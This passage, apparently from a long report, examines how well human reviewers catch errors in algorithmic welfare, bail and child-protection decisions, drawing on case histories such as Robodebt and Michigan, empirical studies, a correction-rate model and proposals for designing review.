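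A thought experiment can't establish how the new tribunal will behave, and Carney may underestimate how much a scandal of this size will change the way officials treat adverse rulings. But the weakness he identifies does not depend on bad faith. A tribunal member deciding one person's appeal sees only that person's file, and unless somebody has a duty to look for the same error in other files, the ruling affects only that person. Appeal bodies can be designed to do more, but they need powers beyond the individual case.

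Compensation for Robodebt has come mainly through a class action. The Federal Court approved a first settlement in 2021, but the claimants later appealed because they thought it was too small. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, and the court approved this on 23 June 2026. Including costs, the second settlement brings the scheme's total bill to about A$2.4 billion.

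## Studies of people who check algorithmic scores

Michigan bans fraud findings based solely on a computer mismatch, so a person must take part in each finding. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) doubts that such rules protect people. He collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on risk scores in American criminal justice and child protection.

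| What the document asks for | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | An agency can avoid the rule by having someone approve every result |
| Human discretion over the final decision | 14 | People tend to override the algorithm in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | None of the documents defines it, and the measures they suggest do little to improve decisions |

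Green's first general objection is that people can't do the checking that these policies assign to them. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making a prediction. The usual remedies are weak, and Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong, and research in which automation bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify.

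The second objection is that a human-review requirement makes faulty systems look safe and moves the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed the investigation and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks this objection would hold even if reviewers did their job well, since leaders would still be less accountable for their choice of system. That is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows which systems agencies would have abandoned without a reviewer to point to. Agencies don't always need that reassurance, since Michigan and Australia both introduced faulty systems while cutting back human checks.

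The first objection is easier to test, and four studies bear on it. None of them involved people who check benefit denials.

### An online experiment with a bail score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, built a risk score from American court records and recruited 554 members of the public online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants whom courts had released before trial, and estimated the chance, in steps of 10 per cent, that each defendant would miss a court date or commit a crime while awaiting trial. Green and Chen randomly assigned 304 participants to see the score's estimate as well and 250 to work without it.

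For each estimate, participants earned a reward equal to 1 minus the square of the error. If a defendant caused no problem, an estimate of 0 per cent earned 1, 50 per cent earned 0.75, and 100 per cent earned nothing. A false alarm in the table is a high-risk estimate for a defendant who caused no problem.

| | Average reward | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
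| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People did better with the score than without it, but they would have done better still by copying it. Of those who saw it, only 24 per cent did better than the score, and 64 per cent did worse. Their ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the 25 defendants they assessed, and the most confident participants tended to do worse.

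The reward scale makes all three results look better than they are. Someone who answered 50 per cent every time would have earned 0.75. About 30 per cent of released defendants in the full dataset violated their release terms. If the same was true of the sample, someone who answered 30 per cent every time would have earned 0.79, slightly more than the people who saw the score did.

The experiment also gave people little chance to correct the score. The profiles contained the five facts that the score used, plus the defendant's race and gender. The participants were not judges, and half of them finished the session within 12 minutes, which leaves less than 30 seconds per defendant. The extra information may have done harm. When the score was higher than the estimates of people who had not seen it, its upward influence on participants' estimates was about 26 per cent stronger for black defendants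 than for white ones.

### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that reviewers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were more capable. Call screeners there listen to reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. The tool labels a case a "mandatory screen-in" if its score for the risk that a child will be taken into care is 18 or more. Screeners need a supervisor's approval to close such a case.

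Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had returned zeros in place of real values, so screeners had seen some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had seen and done, using 11,802 reports in which the screener had a choice. The accident is unusually valuable because ethics boards would be unlikely to let researchers show false scores in real child-protection cases.

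Screeners chose investigation for 66 per cent of all cases with the mandatory label, but for only 57 per cent of those given it by mistake. They overrode the other 43 per cent of the wrong labels, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. Some of the investigations that followed a wrong label may still have been justified, because the call can reveal a danger that the county's records do not.

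The results were better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent nearly 60 per cent for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent otherwise. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This suggests that the screeners had picked up real problems. Their decisions showed no such clear pattern when the score was too high, except at the top of the scale. That is less encouraging for welfare decisions, because a score that is too high resembles a false fraud flag.

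A score counted as wrong if it differed from the tool's own recalculated score, which may also misjudge the danger to a child. Most of the errors were small, and the screeners may not have noticed any of them. A screener who heard an alarming call and sent the case on would have corrected for a low score without suspecting that it was wrong. Nothing in the study suggests that screeners discovered the fault itself.

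De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several reasons for the screeners' success but could not test them separately. The screeners had the time and access to check the county's original records, which held the right values even when the score had been calculated from false zeros. They had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. The tool also didn't explain its score. An explanation might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have led screeners to think they didn't need to look further.

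### Judges who overrule bail recommendations

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied about 60 judges in a large city in the eastern United States who were free to ignore an algorithm's recommendations. The judges received a report on each defendant with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The law required them to release most people while minimising missed court dates and new arrests. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

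A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or get arrested again. If releasing the 80 defendants the algorithm scored lowest would have led to only 14 such cases, the judge's overrides made the choice less accurate.

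Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within similar shifts, much as Sweden's booking system did with jobseekers. Lenient judges released many defendants whom strict judges would have detained. The researchers could use those defendants' behaviour to estimate how everyone with a given score would have behaved if released.

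In the 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues estimate that judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than chance. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, so the weaker judges were not simply pursuing a different legal goal.

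The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and in cases that looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. The two groups differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the person could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid cases. After hearing about one defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no measurable change in misconduct.

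### An unemployment forecast in Fribourg

The experiment in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) has the setting closest to a welfare office. It took place in job centres in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, where an algorithm predicted how long each newly registered jobseeker would stay unemployed. The canton wanted caseworkers to give early help to people predicted to stay unemployed for a long time. The main sample covers 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers who registered between October 2013 and February 2014. Each caseworker first recorded their own forecast, then saw the algorithm's forecast for a random half of their clients.

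The forecast explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, whereas the caseworkers' own forecasts explained 3.3 per cent. The caseworkers took the forecast into account, but it changed their expectations only slightly.

When the prediction was 90 days or less, caseworkers who saw it were about 6 percentage points more likely to hold a second meeting with the jobseeker within 30 days. Those jobseekers were also about 7 percentage points more likely to find work within three months, with no sign of lower pay afterwards. Caseworkers did not increase their effort for jobseekers with long predictions, the group that the canton had wanted to help.

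Arni and Körtner attribute this to fear of blame. A supervisor who sees that a jobseeker with a good forecast is still unemployed may conclude that the caseworker did too little, whereas a bad forecast gives the caseworker an excuse. Without the forecasts, caseworkers showed no such preference for people they expected to find work quickly, which counts against the simpler explanation that they liked easy cases. But the researchers devised their explanation to fit the results, and it assumes that supervisors saw and used the forecasts. They did not test it by hiding the forecasts from some supervisors.

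The experiment shows that a person with full control over a decision can still respond to a score in a way that defeats its purpose. It provides little evidence about whether caseworkers can catch errors, because the forecast did not come with a proposed decision to approve or override.

### Why the results differ

The clearest difference is in what the reviewers knew that the system did not.

| Study | Information beyond the system's | Time per case | Did departures from the system help? |
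|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | Race and gender | Under 30 seconds for half the participants | Usually not |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The call, and correct county records | Not measured | Often, mainly when the score was too low |
| Angelova and colleagues | Details of the charge, housing, notes on mental health | Usually decided before a hearing of under five minutes | For about one judge in ten |
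| Arni and Körtner | An interview with the jobseeker | A meeting, then further contact | Not tested |

Reviewers need extra information to improve on an algorithm's decisions, but it is not enough. All the bail judges received the same kind of report, yet most made worse decisions when they departed from the algorithm. In Sweden, the caseworkers had all spoken to the jobseeker, but only a fifth chose better than the tool.

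The type of mistake probably matters more. In Allegheny County the score was wrong because it was calculated from false values, and a screener could look up the true ones. Bail judges and Swedish caseworkers have only a forecast to dispute. Green's first objection is well supported for forecasts, but much weaker for errors of fact such as Telangana's false database matches.

Good reviewers do not simply have more experience than bad ones. The better and worse bail judges had served for similar lengths of time, though the worse ones were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. Allegheny's screeners had more specific experience, having practised the task without a score. Staff who join after a tool is introduced may never get that practice.

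One-sided feedback may explain why the judges learned so little from years on the job. A judge hears about a released defendant who commits a violent crime, but can't learn that someone she detained would have caused no trouble. The weaker judges' reaction to vivid cases is what one would expect from such feedback. Benefit officials, who hear more about overpayments than about wrongful denials, may learn equally one-sided lessons. None of the four studies varied feedback, so this remains a hypothesis.

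The evidence on time is also weak. The online participants decided quickly and the judges held short hearings, but the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute their results to speed. The judges who did well and those who did badly worked in the same court with the same brief hearings, so short hearings can't explain much of the gap between them, though they might explain why so few judges did well.

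### Overrides as a limited budget

These studies treat each override as a separate choice. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) instead models a caseworker who can make only a limited number of overrides, so using one now leaves fewer for later. The limit can come from scarce housing places, managers' objections, or the time each override takes.

In their model the caseworker sees one case at a time and knows how much good an override would do in it. She should use one only if that gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later. With *n* cases left, including the present one, and *k* overrides left, the threshold is

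V(*n* − 1, *k*) − V(*n* − 1, *k* − 1)

where V is the total benefit she can expect from the remaining cases. The first term is what she can expect if she saves the override, and the second is what she can expect if she spends it. The difference is the price of using it now.

Suppose a reviewer has one override and two cases left. An override in the second case is equally likely to bring a benefit of 0 or 10. Saving the override is therefore worth 5 on average, so she should use it on the first case only if the gain there is at least 5. If she had two overrides, the threshold would be zero and she could correct every mistake she saw.

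The main mathematical result is that how often a reviewer overrides depends on how unequal the gains from overriding are, not on their overall size, because doubling every gain also doubles the value of waiting. If most useful overrides do about the same amount of good, she has little reason to wait and will use them early, but she should save them if most do a little good and a few prevent a disaster.

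A caseworker who expects her manager to tolerate no more than five overrides a month may recognise a wrongful denial of benefits and let it stand, because the family would lose only a small sum and she is saving the override for someone who might lose their home. That would be a sensible way to use a limited number of overrides, but it would still deny the family money they are entitled to. This is another reason an override rate can be low when reviewers are neither biased nor careless.

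Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or scarcer transitional housing. When people had recently left a service and freed up places, caseworkers more often departed from the usual rule to place households there, which fits the model. They also did so more often on Mondays and early in the financial year, but the researchers acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could have caused this. The researchers inferred the usual rule from past decisions, so the records do not show caseworkers overruling a live algorithm.

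The model assumes that the caseworker always knows when an override will help, so more overrides can never make things worse. Angelova and colleagues found that this was not true of most of the bail judges they studied, whose results might have improved with a smaller budget for overrides.

### Tests of workload, training and accountability

Recent research on workload consists mostly of theory and tests on machines. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a reviewer checks a draft only if the risk of error seems high enough to justify the time. As the queue grows, time becomes more valuable and the reviewer lets riskier drafts through unchecked. The logic is sound, but the paper does not measure the size of the effect in people.

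*Counting the Bandages* (2026) directly varied how much a reviewer could check, but the reviewer was an AI model. The model checked drafts containing twelve figures from a company's accounts and could look up a fixed number of them in the original. It caught none of the defective drafts with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three, and all of them with nine. According to the paper, these results are not direct evidence about people. Unlike a clerk, the model also did not get tired or have people waiting.

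*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants reviewed court rulings against people who had not responded to a lawsuit. It is relevant to systems like Michigan's, which treated silence as evidence of fraud. The researchers trained the participants and gave only some of them an AI tool's recommendations. Participants had up to ten minutes per case, while court staff typically spend about four. The experiment can therefore test the effect of the tool, but not of having less time or no training.

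The best evidence on training is still the older research that Green cites, in which training reduced some automation bias without eliminating it. That research comes largely from settings such as aircraft cockpits, so it may be weak evidence about training clerks to spot false database matches.

The effect of accountability has been tested more directly, mainly in American bail courts. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards. Public scrutiny made them follow the algorithm more often without making their decisions more accurate. Voters are far more likely to hear about a released defendant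 who commits a crime than about a harmless one in jail, so the judges were mainly scrutinised for mistaken releases.

Recommendations can also protect the person who decides. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases, probably because leniency was less risky for judges when they could point to the algorithm if something went wrong. If benefit officials respond in the same way, following a recommendation would be safer for them, whether it was to pay or to refuse.

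Researchers can run such studies in public agencies. The Fribourg trial is one example. Another is *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on how people and an algorithm interact in child protection. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines how to test AI for public services, includes no observations of reviewers' actual decisions and still lists testing them as future work.

None of the studies above randomly gave some officials who review benefit denials more time, better training or protection from blame for honest overrides, and independently established which denials were wrong. The two studies from employment services, in Sweden and Fribourg, concern forecasts about jobseekers, and neither measured how many wrongful denials officials recognised or reversed. The claim that more time or training would help welfare officials catch more wrongful denials therefore rests on the case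 histories and on inference from other fields.

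## Where human review failed and where it worked

None of those studies measured how many wrongful denials welfare officials catch, but the case histories show roughly where the correction of errors failed. The last column of the table gives the first obstacle a wrongly denied person faced: they could not reach a reviewer, the reviewer did not recognize the error, the reviewer lacked the power to reverse it, or the reviewer had that power but did not use it. The table includes Allegheny County's child-protection tool for comparison.

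| Case | Reviewer | Time available | Power to reverse | What the reviewer stood to gain or lose | First condition to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jharkhand ration shops, 2016–17 | Ration dealer | Enough to recognise a regular customer | None in the software | Could sell grain that rejected customers left behind | Power |
| Anganwadi centres, from July 2025 | Anganwadi worker | Over three minutes per scan, on top of other duties | None; from February 2026, supervisors could approve other documents | Threats of dismissal over failed matches | Power |
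| Telangana ration cards | Ration official | Unknown | Yes, with reasons and evidence | The state counted cancellations as savings | Reaching a reviewer |
| Rural jobs scheme, from July 2025 | Village council clerk | No extra staff for daily checks | Yes, until the wage bill | Discipline over missing photographs, no known penalty for unpaid workers | Reaching a reviewer |
| Polish job centres | Counsellor | Interviews of about five minutes | Yes, with a written reason | More work after moving someone out of profile III | Recognition or use |
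| Swedish employment service | Caseworker | One remote meeting | Yes, though one kind of change needed a committee | Not documented | Recognition |
| Michigan fraud findings | Examiner, in some cases | Short, because of a backlog | Limited by a rule that treated silence as fraud | Pressure to find more fraud | Reaching a reviewer |
| Australian benefit debts | Tribunal member | Enough to examine the calculation | Yes, one debt at a time | No known penalty | Reaching a reviewer |
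| Allegheny child protection | Call screener | Enough to consult county records | Yes, with a supervisor's approval at high scores | Not documented | Recognition, when scores were too high |

In Telangana, Michigan, Australia and the rural jobs scheme, people could lose food or money before anyone who could help had looked at their case. In Jharkhand's ration shops and at anganwadi centres, the person at the counter often knew the customer but had no authority to act on it. So in six of the eight welfare cases, giving reviewers more time or training would not have removed the first obstacle.

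Poland is hard to classify. Counsellors probably missed many errors in five-minute interviews, but a large minority of staff thought the tool was useless, so some of them must have seen bad results and left them uncorrected. In Sweden, most caseworkers made worse choices than the tool, although a wrong forecast is not the same as a wrongful denial.

These classifications involve judgement. Most of the cases became known because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often each kind of failure occurs in welfare systems generally.

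### The correction rate as a product

The four conditions can be written as a formula:

correction rate = P(reaches a reviewer) × P(error recognised, if reached) × P(power to reverse, if recognised) × P(power used, if held)

P stands for probability, and the second term is the catch rate. Each term is calculated only from cases that got past the previous step, so multiplying the terms does not assume that the steps are independent. The table applies invented values to 10,000 wrongful denials.

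| Step | Probability | Cases remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a reviewer | 0.4 | 4,000 |
| Reviewer recognises the error | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| Reviewer has the power to reverse it | 0.8 | 1,600 |
| Reviewer uses that power | 0.5 | 800 |

The correction rate is 0.08, although no single step looks disastrous. If reviewers recognised every error they saw, the second probability would rise to 1 and the number of reversals to 1,600. The other 8,400 people would still go without their benefits, 6,000 of them because no reviewer saw their case. If reviewers instead saw every case, and the other probabilities kept their original values, there would be 2,000 reversals.

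In practice the other values might change too. Suppose a publicity campaign doubles the share of cases that reach a reviewer from 0.4 to 0.8, but the agency hires nobody. Each reviewer has half as long per case, and the catch rate falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the agency still reverses 800 denials.

Michigan is a rough example of the limit the first term sets. Only about 7 per cent of its fraud cases went through the appeal system. If wrongly accused people appealed no more often than others, appeals could have corrected at most about 7 per cent of the errors, however good the judges were.

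The formula needs a strict definition of a correction, because officials can recognise an error without restoring the benefit. Officials in Hyderabad accepted that Bismillah Bee had no car, but then refused her rice on another ground. The formula also ignores delay, since it counts one case whether a dealer hands over grain within a minute or a court restores it after seven years.

### Cases in which corrections got through

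Michigan's re-examination of old fraud findings reversed far more errors than its appeals did, mainly because people did not have to complain to have their cases reviewed.

The Allegheny screeners are the best evidence that staff can resist a wrong score during ordinary work. One of their advantages was that they had learned the job before the tool arrived, but that advantage may not last. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a policy brief from a research project in eight European countries, reports that many caseworkers lose specialist knowledge when automated systems are introduced. The brief gives no figures, but if it is right, the share of wrong scores that staff catch in a tool's first year could overstate the share they will catch years later.

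### When only disagreement needs a reason

The last term in the formula depends on what happens to an official who overrides the system, compared with one who agrees with it. Suppose an official is 80 per cent sure that a denial is wrong. Writing up an override is 1 unit of trouble for her, and being blamed for a mistake is 10. Auditors examine every override, but only one wrongful denial in 20 is ever traced to the official who approved it.

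- Overriding has an expected cost of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.
- Agreeing has an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.4.

Agreeing is much safer for her, even though she thinks the denial is probably wrong. If she were certain, her expected burden would be 1 for overriding and 0.5 for agreeing, so the paperwork alone would still discourage her from overriding. If half of all wrongful denials were traced to the official responsible, agreeing when she was 80 per cent sure the denial was wrong would carry an expected burden of 4, and overriding would be safer. The calculation leaves out conscience, which led some anganwadi workers to feed people against the workers' own interests.

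Counsellors in Poland's job centres had to justify a profile only if they changed it, and a British immigration tool has a similar imbalance. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes IPIC, which recommends cases to Home Office officials for particular decisions or enforcement action. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. In August 2025 the campaign group complained that such "design nudges" encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, according to Computer Weekly. The Home Office says staff consider each recommendation and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them, according to a document from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Even without targets, rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it. Neither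 account shows how many bad recommendations officials have accepted because of that extra work.

Albright's study of about 131,000 Kentucky bail cases between 2011 and 2013 comes closer to measuring an effect. Judges could already hear each defendant's risk level before June 2011, when a new law added a recommendation against requiring money for release in low-risk and moderate-risk cases. Judges then became more lenient. Because the recommendation contained no new prediction, this change supports Albright's view that it protected judges from blame. Judges who departed from the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words over the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. This requirement began at the same time as the recommendation, so its separate effect is unclear.

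Reviewers sometimes reject automated labels even when doing so brings more scrutiny than accepting them. The Allegheny screeners rejected many mistaken labels even though each rejection needed a supervisor's approval.

Treating agreement and disagreement with a tool equally does not guarantee useful scrutiny, because the rules may not require reasons for either. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) discusses a risk tool for sentencing nonviolent offenders in Virginia, which used a ticked box to recommend some of them for an alternative to custody. Judges had to write reasons for a sentence outside the guideline range, but the state had widened that range to include the recommended alternative. A judge could therefore follow or ignore the recommendation without explaining why. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that black defendants received sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than those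 of white defendants with the same risk score. Lumbroso acknowledges that this does not show that written reasons would have narrowed the gap. Without them, however, nobody could examine the grounds for an individual sentence, and the disparity was visible only in the statistics.

Officials who are required to give reasons can also give empty ones. Lumbroso points out that people may simply rationalise a decision when they have to explain it after making it, to an audience whose views they know. An official told to justify every approval could paste in "database match confirmed". It would be more informative for her to state what evidence would have changed her mind, such as a record showing that the family had sold the car.

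### Possible failures in a Dutch benefits office

Many of these pressures appear in a study of Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that programmers wrote based on the law, and the city stresses in its public register of algorithms that a caseworker makes the final decision. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues asked eight people from the city government, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society groups to help work out how this arrangement could fail.

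The researchers used a method from safety engineering. They listed the losses to prevent, such as a wrongful denial, and mapped who controls whom and what information flows back. They then looked for actions that could cause a loss under bad conditions, and built a scenario around each. In one scenario, outdated personal data leads the Avola software to recommend a refusal. The caseworker trusts the recommendation because the software seems to just apply the law, and an eligible person gets nothing.

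If that person complains, the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case, who may have made the mistake. The city's risk assessment does not track error rates and describes errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, which leaves no way to check whether they are marginal. Staff who handle complaints one at a time could also miss a fault that affects many people.

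The study suggests that caseworkers may be under time pressure not to disagree with Avola, and may have to write a report for quality-control staff when they do. This suggestion came up in connection with comments by a legal adviser from outside the city government. No caseworker or benefit claimant took part, so nobody could confirm this from experience. De Troya and colleagues map possible failures but do not measure them. An auditor could use their scenarios to decide where to look, but the scenarios are not evidence that the city has wrongly refused anyone.

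### A scale for six American systems

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares six systems already in use. Two look for unemployment fraud, in New York and Michigan. The others assign people to Medicaid health plans in Illinois, help prevent homelessness in Los Angeles County, support young people leaving foster care in Washington state, and score child-protection calls in Allegheny County. Dedyaev scored each system at two or three points in its history, 14 in all, on measures that included human oversight and appeals.

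| Score | Human oversight | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent or nominal | Absent or merely formal |
| 1 | After the algorithm's decision | Available, but the claimant bears the burden and cost |
| 2 | Before the decision, with the system as support | Effective, with penalties suspended during review |
| 3 | Not used | Effective, with the state bearing the cost of errors |

The appeals scale measures more than whether people had a formal right to appeal. Michigan's score fell from 1 at launch to 0 during the period of automatic fraud findings, although that right remained. New York's stayed at 1, even though Dedyaev found that conditions got worse: the appeal board presumed guilt, the agency found fraud without having to prove intent, and claimants could not reach live staff.

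The oversight scale is weaker. It records where a person enters the process and uses the rate at which reviewers reject the system's recommendations to test whether the oversight is real. An office whose reviewers reject the wrong recommendations would pass that test. One researcher did all the scoring, so nobody checked whether a second person would reach the same results.

Dedyaev concludes that the decisive factor is who bears the consequences of a false positive. A false positive in Los Angeles may give someone help they did not need, while one in Michigan left the claimant with a penalty. The comparison is useful, but the argument is partly circular because the article also looks at who bears the consequences when judging whether a system supports or controls people. It gives the Los Angeles system no appeals score on the grounds that the system makes no adverse decisions, but someone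 the model overlooks could still miss out on help.

### Was the real fault in the rule or the data?

Dedyaev's conclusion fits a rival explanation of all the cases, which is that the software applied a bad rule or used bad data. If so, better reviewers might have changed little.

The Australian case is the strongest evidence for this view, since averaging income could not show what anyone had earned in a given fortnight. But averaging caused widespread harm only after the government removed the officers who used to look for better evidence.

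In Michigan, the rule about missing replies applied to staff as well as to the software. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that a person could carry out any stage of the process except generating the questionnaire, so even a careful examiner depended on a form the software had produced. The agency established more than 26,000 cases of fraud in 2014, over five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015). Because the rules changed and staff were removed at the same time, their effects on this increase can't be separated.

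Jharkhand's reconciliation policy and Poland's shortage of places also fit this explanation. More overrides by Polish counsellors might have changed who got the places without adding any.

The explanation fits Telangana less well, because a home visit there could have disproved many false matches. It partly fits cases where fingerprint or face checks failed. Training dealers and anganwadi workers better would have changed little, because many already knew the customer. But the bad rule was that they couldn't override a failed check, so changing it would have meant relying more on human review.

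The earlier invented figures show why the quality of the rule and data matters so much. With 10,000 wrongful denials and a correction rate of 8 per cent, 9,200 people remain wrongly denied. If reviewers recognised every wrongful denial they saw, 8,400 would remain. If a better rule and better data halved the number of wrongful denials, 4,600 would remain, even with no improvement in review. Review alone would have to correct 54 per cent of wrongful denials to match that, which is impossible while only 40 per cent of cases reach a reviewer.

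Halving the errors may be hard, and a looser matching rule could let more ineligible people through. Agencies also need someone to examine individual cases to discover that a rule is bad, as Australian tribunal members did with averaging.

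## Designing human review of AI systems

Better rules and data can prevent many wrongful denials, but reviewers still have to find the rest. How well they can do that depends largely on how the agency sets their caseloads, designs their screens and chooses which of their decisions to check. Evidence on these choices is limited. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report from two American advocacy groups, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) write that existing research gives no concrete answer about which oversight techniques suit benefits agencies. The case for each option therefore rests mainly on how it would work and on what went wrong in places that lacked it.

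### Limit adverse decisions to what reviewers can check

Suppose an agency has five reviewers, each with 360 minutes a day for casework, and a careful check takes 12 minutes. The team has 1,800 minutes a day, enough for 150 careful checks. If the software flags 1,200 people a day and the agency sends all their cases for review, each case gets 1.5 minutes.

| Cases a day | Minutes per case with five reviewers | Reviewers needed for 12 minutes per case |
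|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12 | 5 |
| 600 | 3 | 20 |
| 1,200 | 1.5 | 40 |

The agency could hire 35 more reviewers, or it could limit itself to 150 adverse decisions a day and keep paying everyone else until someone has checked their case. The limit would cost money because some of those people will be ineligible. The queue would also grow by 1,050 cases a day, so the agency would have to demand stronger evidence before the software flags anyone. But the limit would prevent the agency from cutting people off faster than it can examine their cases. Australia did the opposite with Robodebt, dropping the officers' checks and sending out far more notices.

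Managers could get around a limit on reviewers' caseloads by deciding that a careful check takes three minutes, so they would need to show that reviewers still catch errors at that speed.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to gather ideas for better interfaces, so they provide little evidence of how many errors people miss at that pace.

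*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Colorado's unemployment insurance agency. Staff wrote follow-up questions for claimants and employers in old cases, without the pressure of a backlog. Quality reviewers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the new questions to the agency's original ones in 56 per cent of 105 comparisons, and the originals in 26 per cent. The extra time may explain the improvement, but the staff also knew they were in a study, had a more convenient screen, and may have been better than average to begin with.

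### Keep paying while someone checks

If an agency stops a benefit before reviewing the case, the claimant goes without it for as long as the review takes. Families in Telangana had no rations while officials carried out the recheck that the Supreme Court had ordered. If the agency continues the benefit during the review, its managers have a reason to finish quickly, because delay costs the agency money.

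In an invented example, the software recommends stopping payments of 100 a week to 100 people, and a four-week review finds that 30 of them were eligible. Stopping payments during the review would withhold 12,000 from eligible people, while continuing them would give 28,000 to ineligible people. Continuing is the better policy if withholding a sum from an eligible person does at least 2.3 times as much harm as overpaying the same sum to someone else. That is easy to believe when people need the money for food, because back pay arrives too late to prevent missed meals. If only five of the 100 were eligible, the ratio would be 19, and the argument for continuing would be much less clear. A two-week review would halve both amounts.

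The agency can recover some of the overpayments, although this leaves poor people with debts. The rule also doesn't help new applicants, who have no benefit to continue. They would need a provisional benefit, such as a month's grain for the widow with worn fingerprints while an official confirms her identity. The cases from Telangana, Michigan and Australia show the harm that stopping benefits first can do, but they don't show how much it would have cost to keep paying them.

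### Ask for the reviewer's judgement first

People are more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists this effect, called anchoring, among the obstacles to effective oversight. An agency can reduce it by hiding the system's result until the reviewer has recorded a decision. If the two differ, the reviewer has a reason to look at the case again, and the record shows what she decided before seeing the result.

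Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm when prompted to make a preliminary decision, but he thinks the method needs more testing. The Fribourg caseworkers recorded their own forecasts first and gave the algorithm's forecasts little weight. This was fortunate because the algorithm was poor, but giving a good algorithm so little weight would have reduced its value.

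The reviewer has to work through the whole file without the software's help, which uses up much of the time that automation was supposed to save. She may also guess the hidden recommendation if the agency sends her only cases that the software recommends refusing, so the agency would have to mix in cases that the software had passed. If these made up half the files, the five reviewers could check only 75 proposed refusals a day. This method may be more practical for a sample of cases or for the most serious decisions.

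### Require a reason for agreeing too

Polish counsellors had to justify only their overrides. An agency can remove that imbalance by asking reviewers in every case what evidence they checked and what it showed. If answering takes two minutes, each case takes 14 minutes instead of 12, and the team's daily total falls from 150 cases to about 128.

The agency could also drop written reasons for overrides. That would be cheaper, but a tribunal or auditor would have less to examine. According to Green, researchers still need to evaluate requirements for written justifications and supervisors' approval for overrides. The evidence for requiring reviewers to explain why they agree with the system is no better. The most dependable benefit of that requirement is probably the record it creates, since a note such as "did not contact the employer" shows the next person where to look.

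### Recheck agreements and insert known errors

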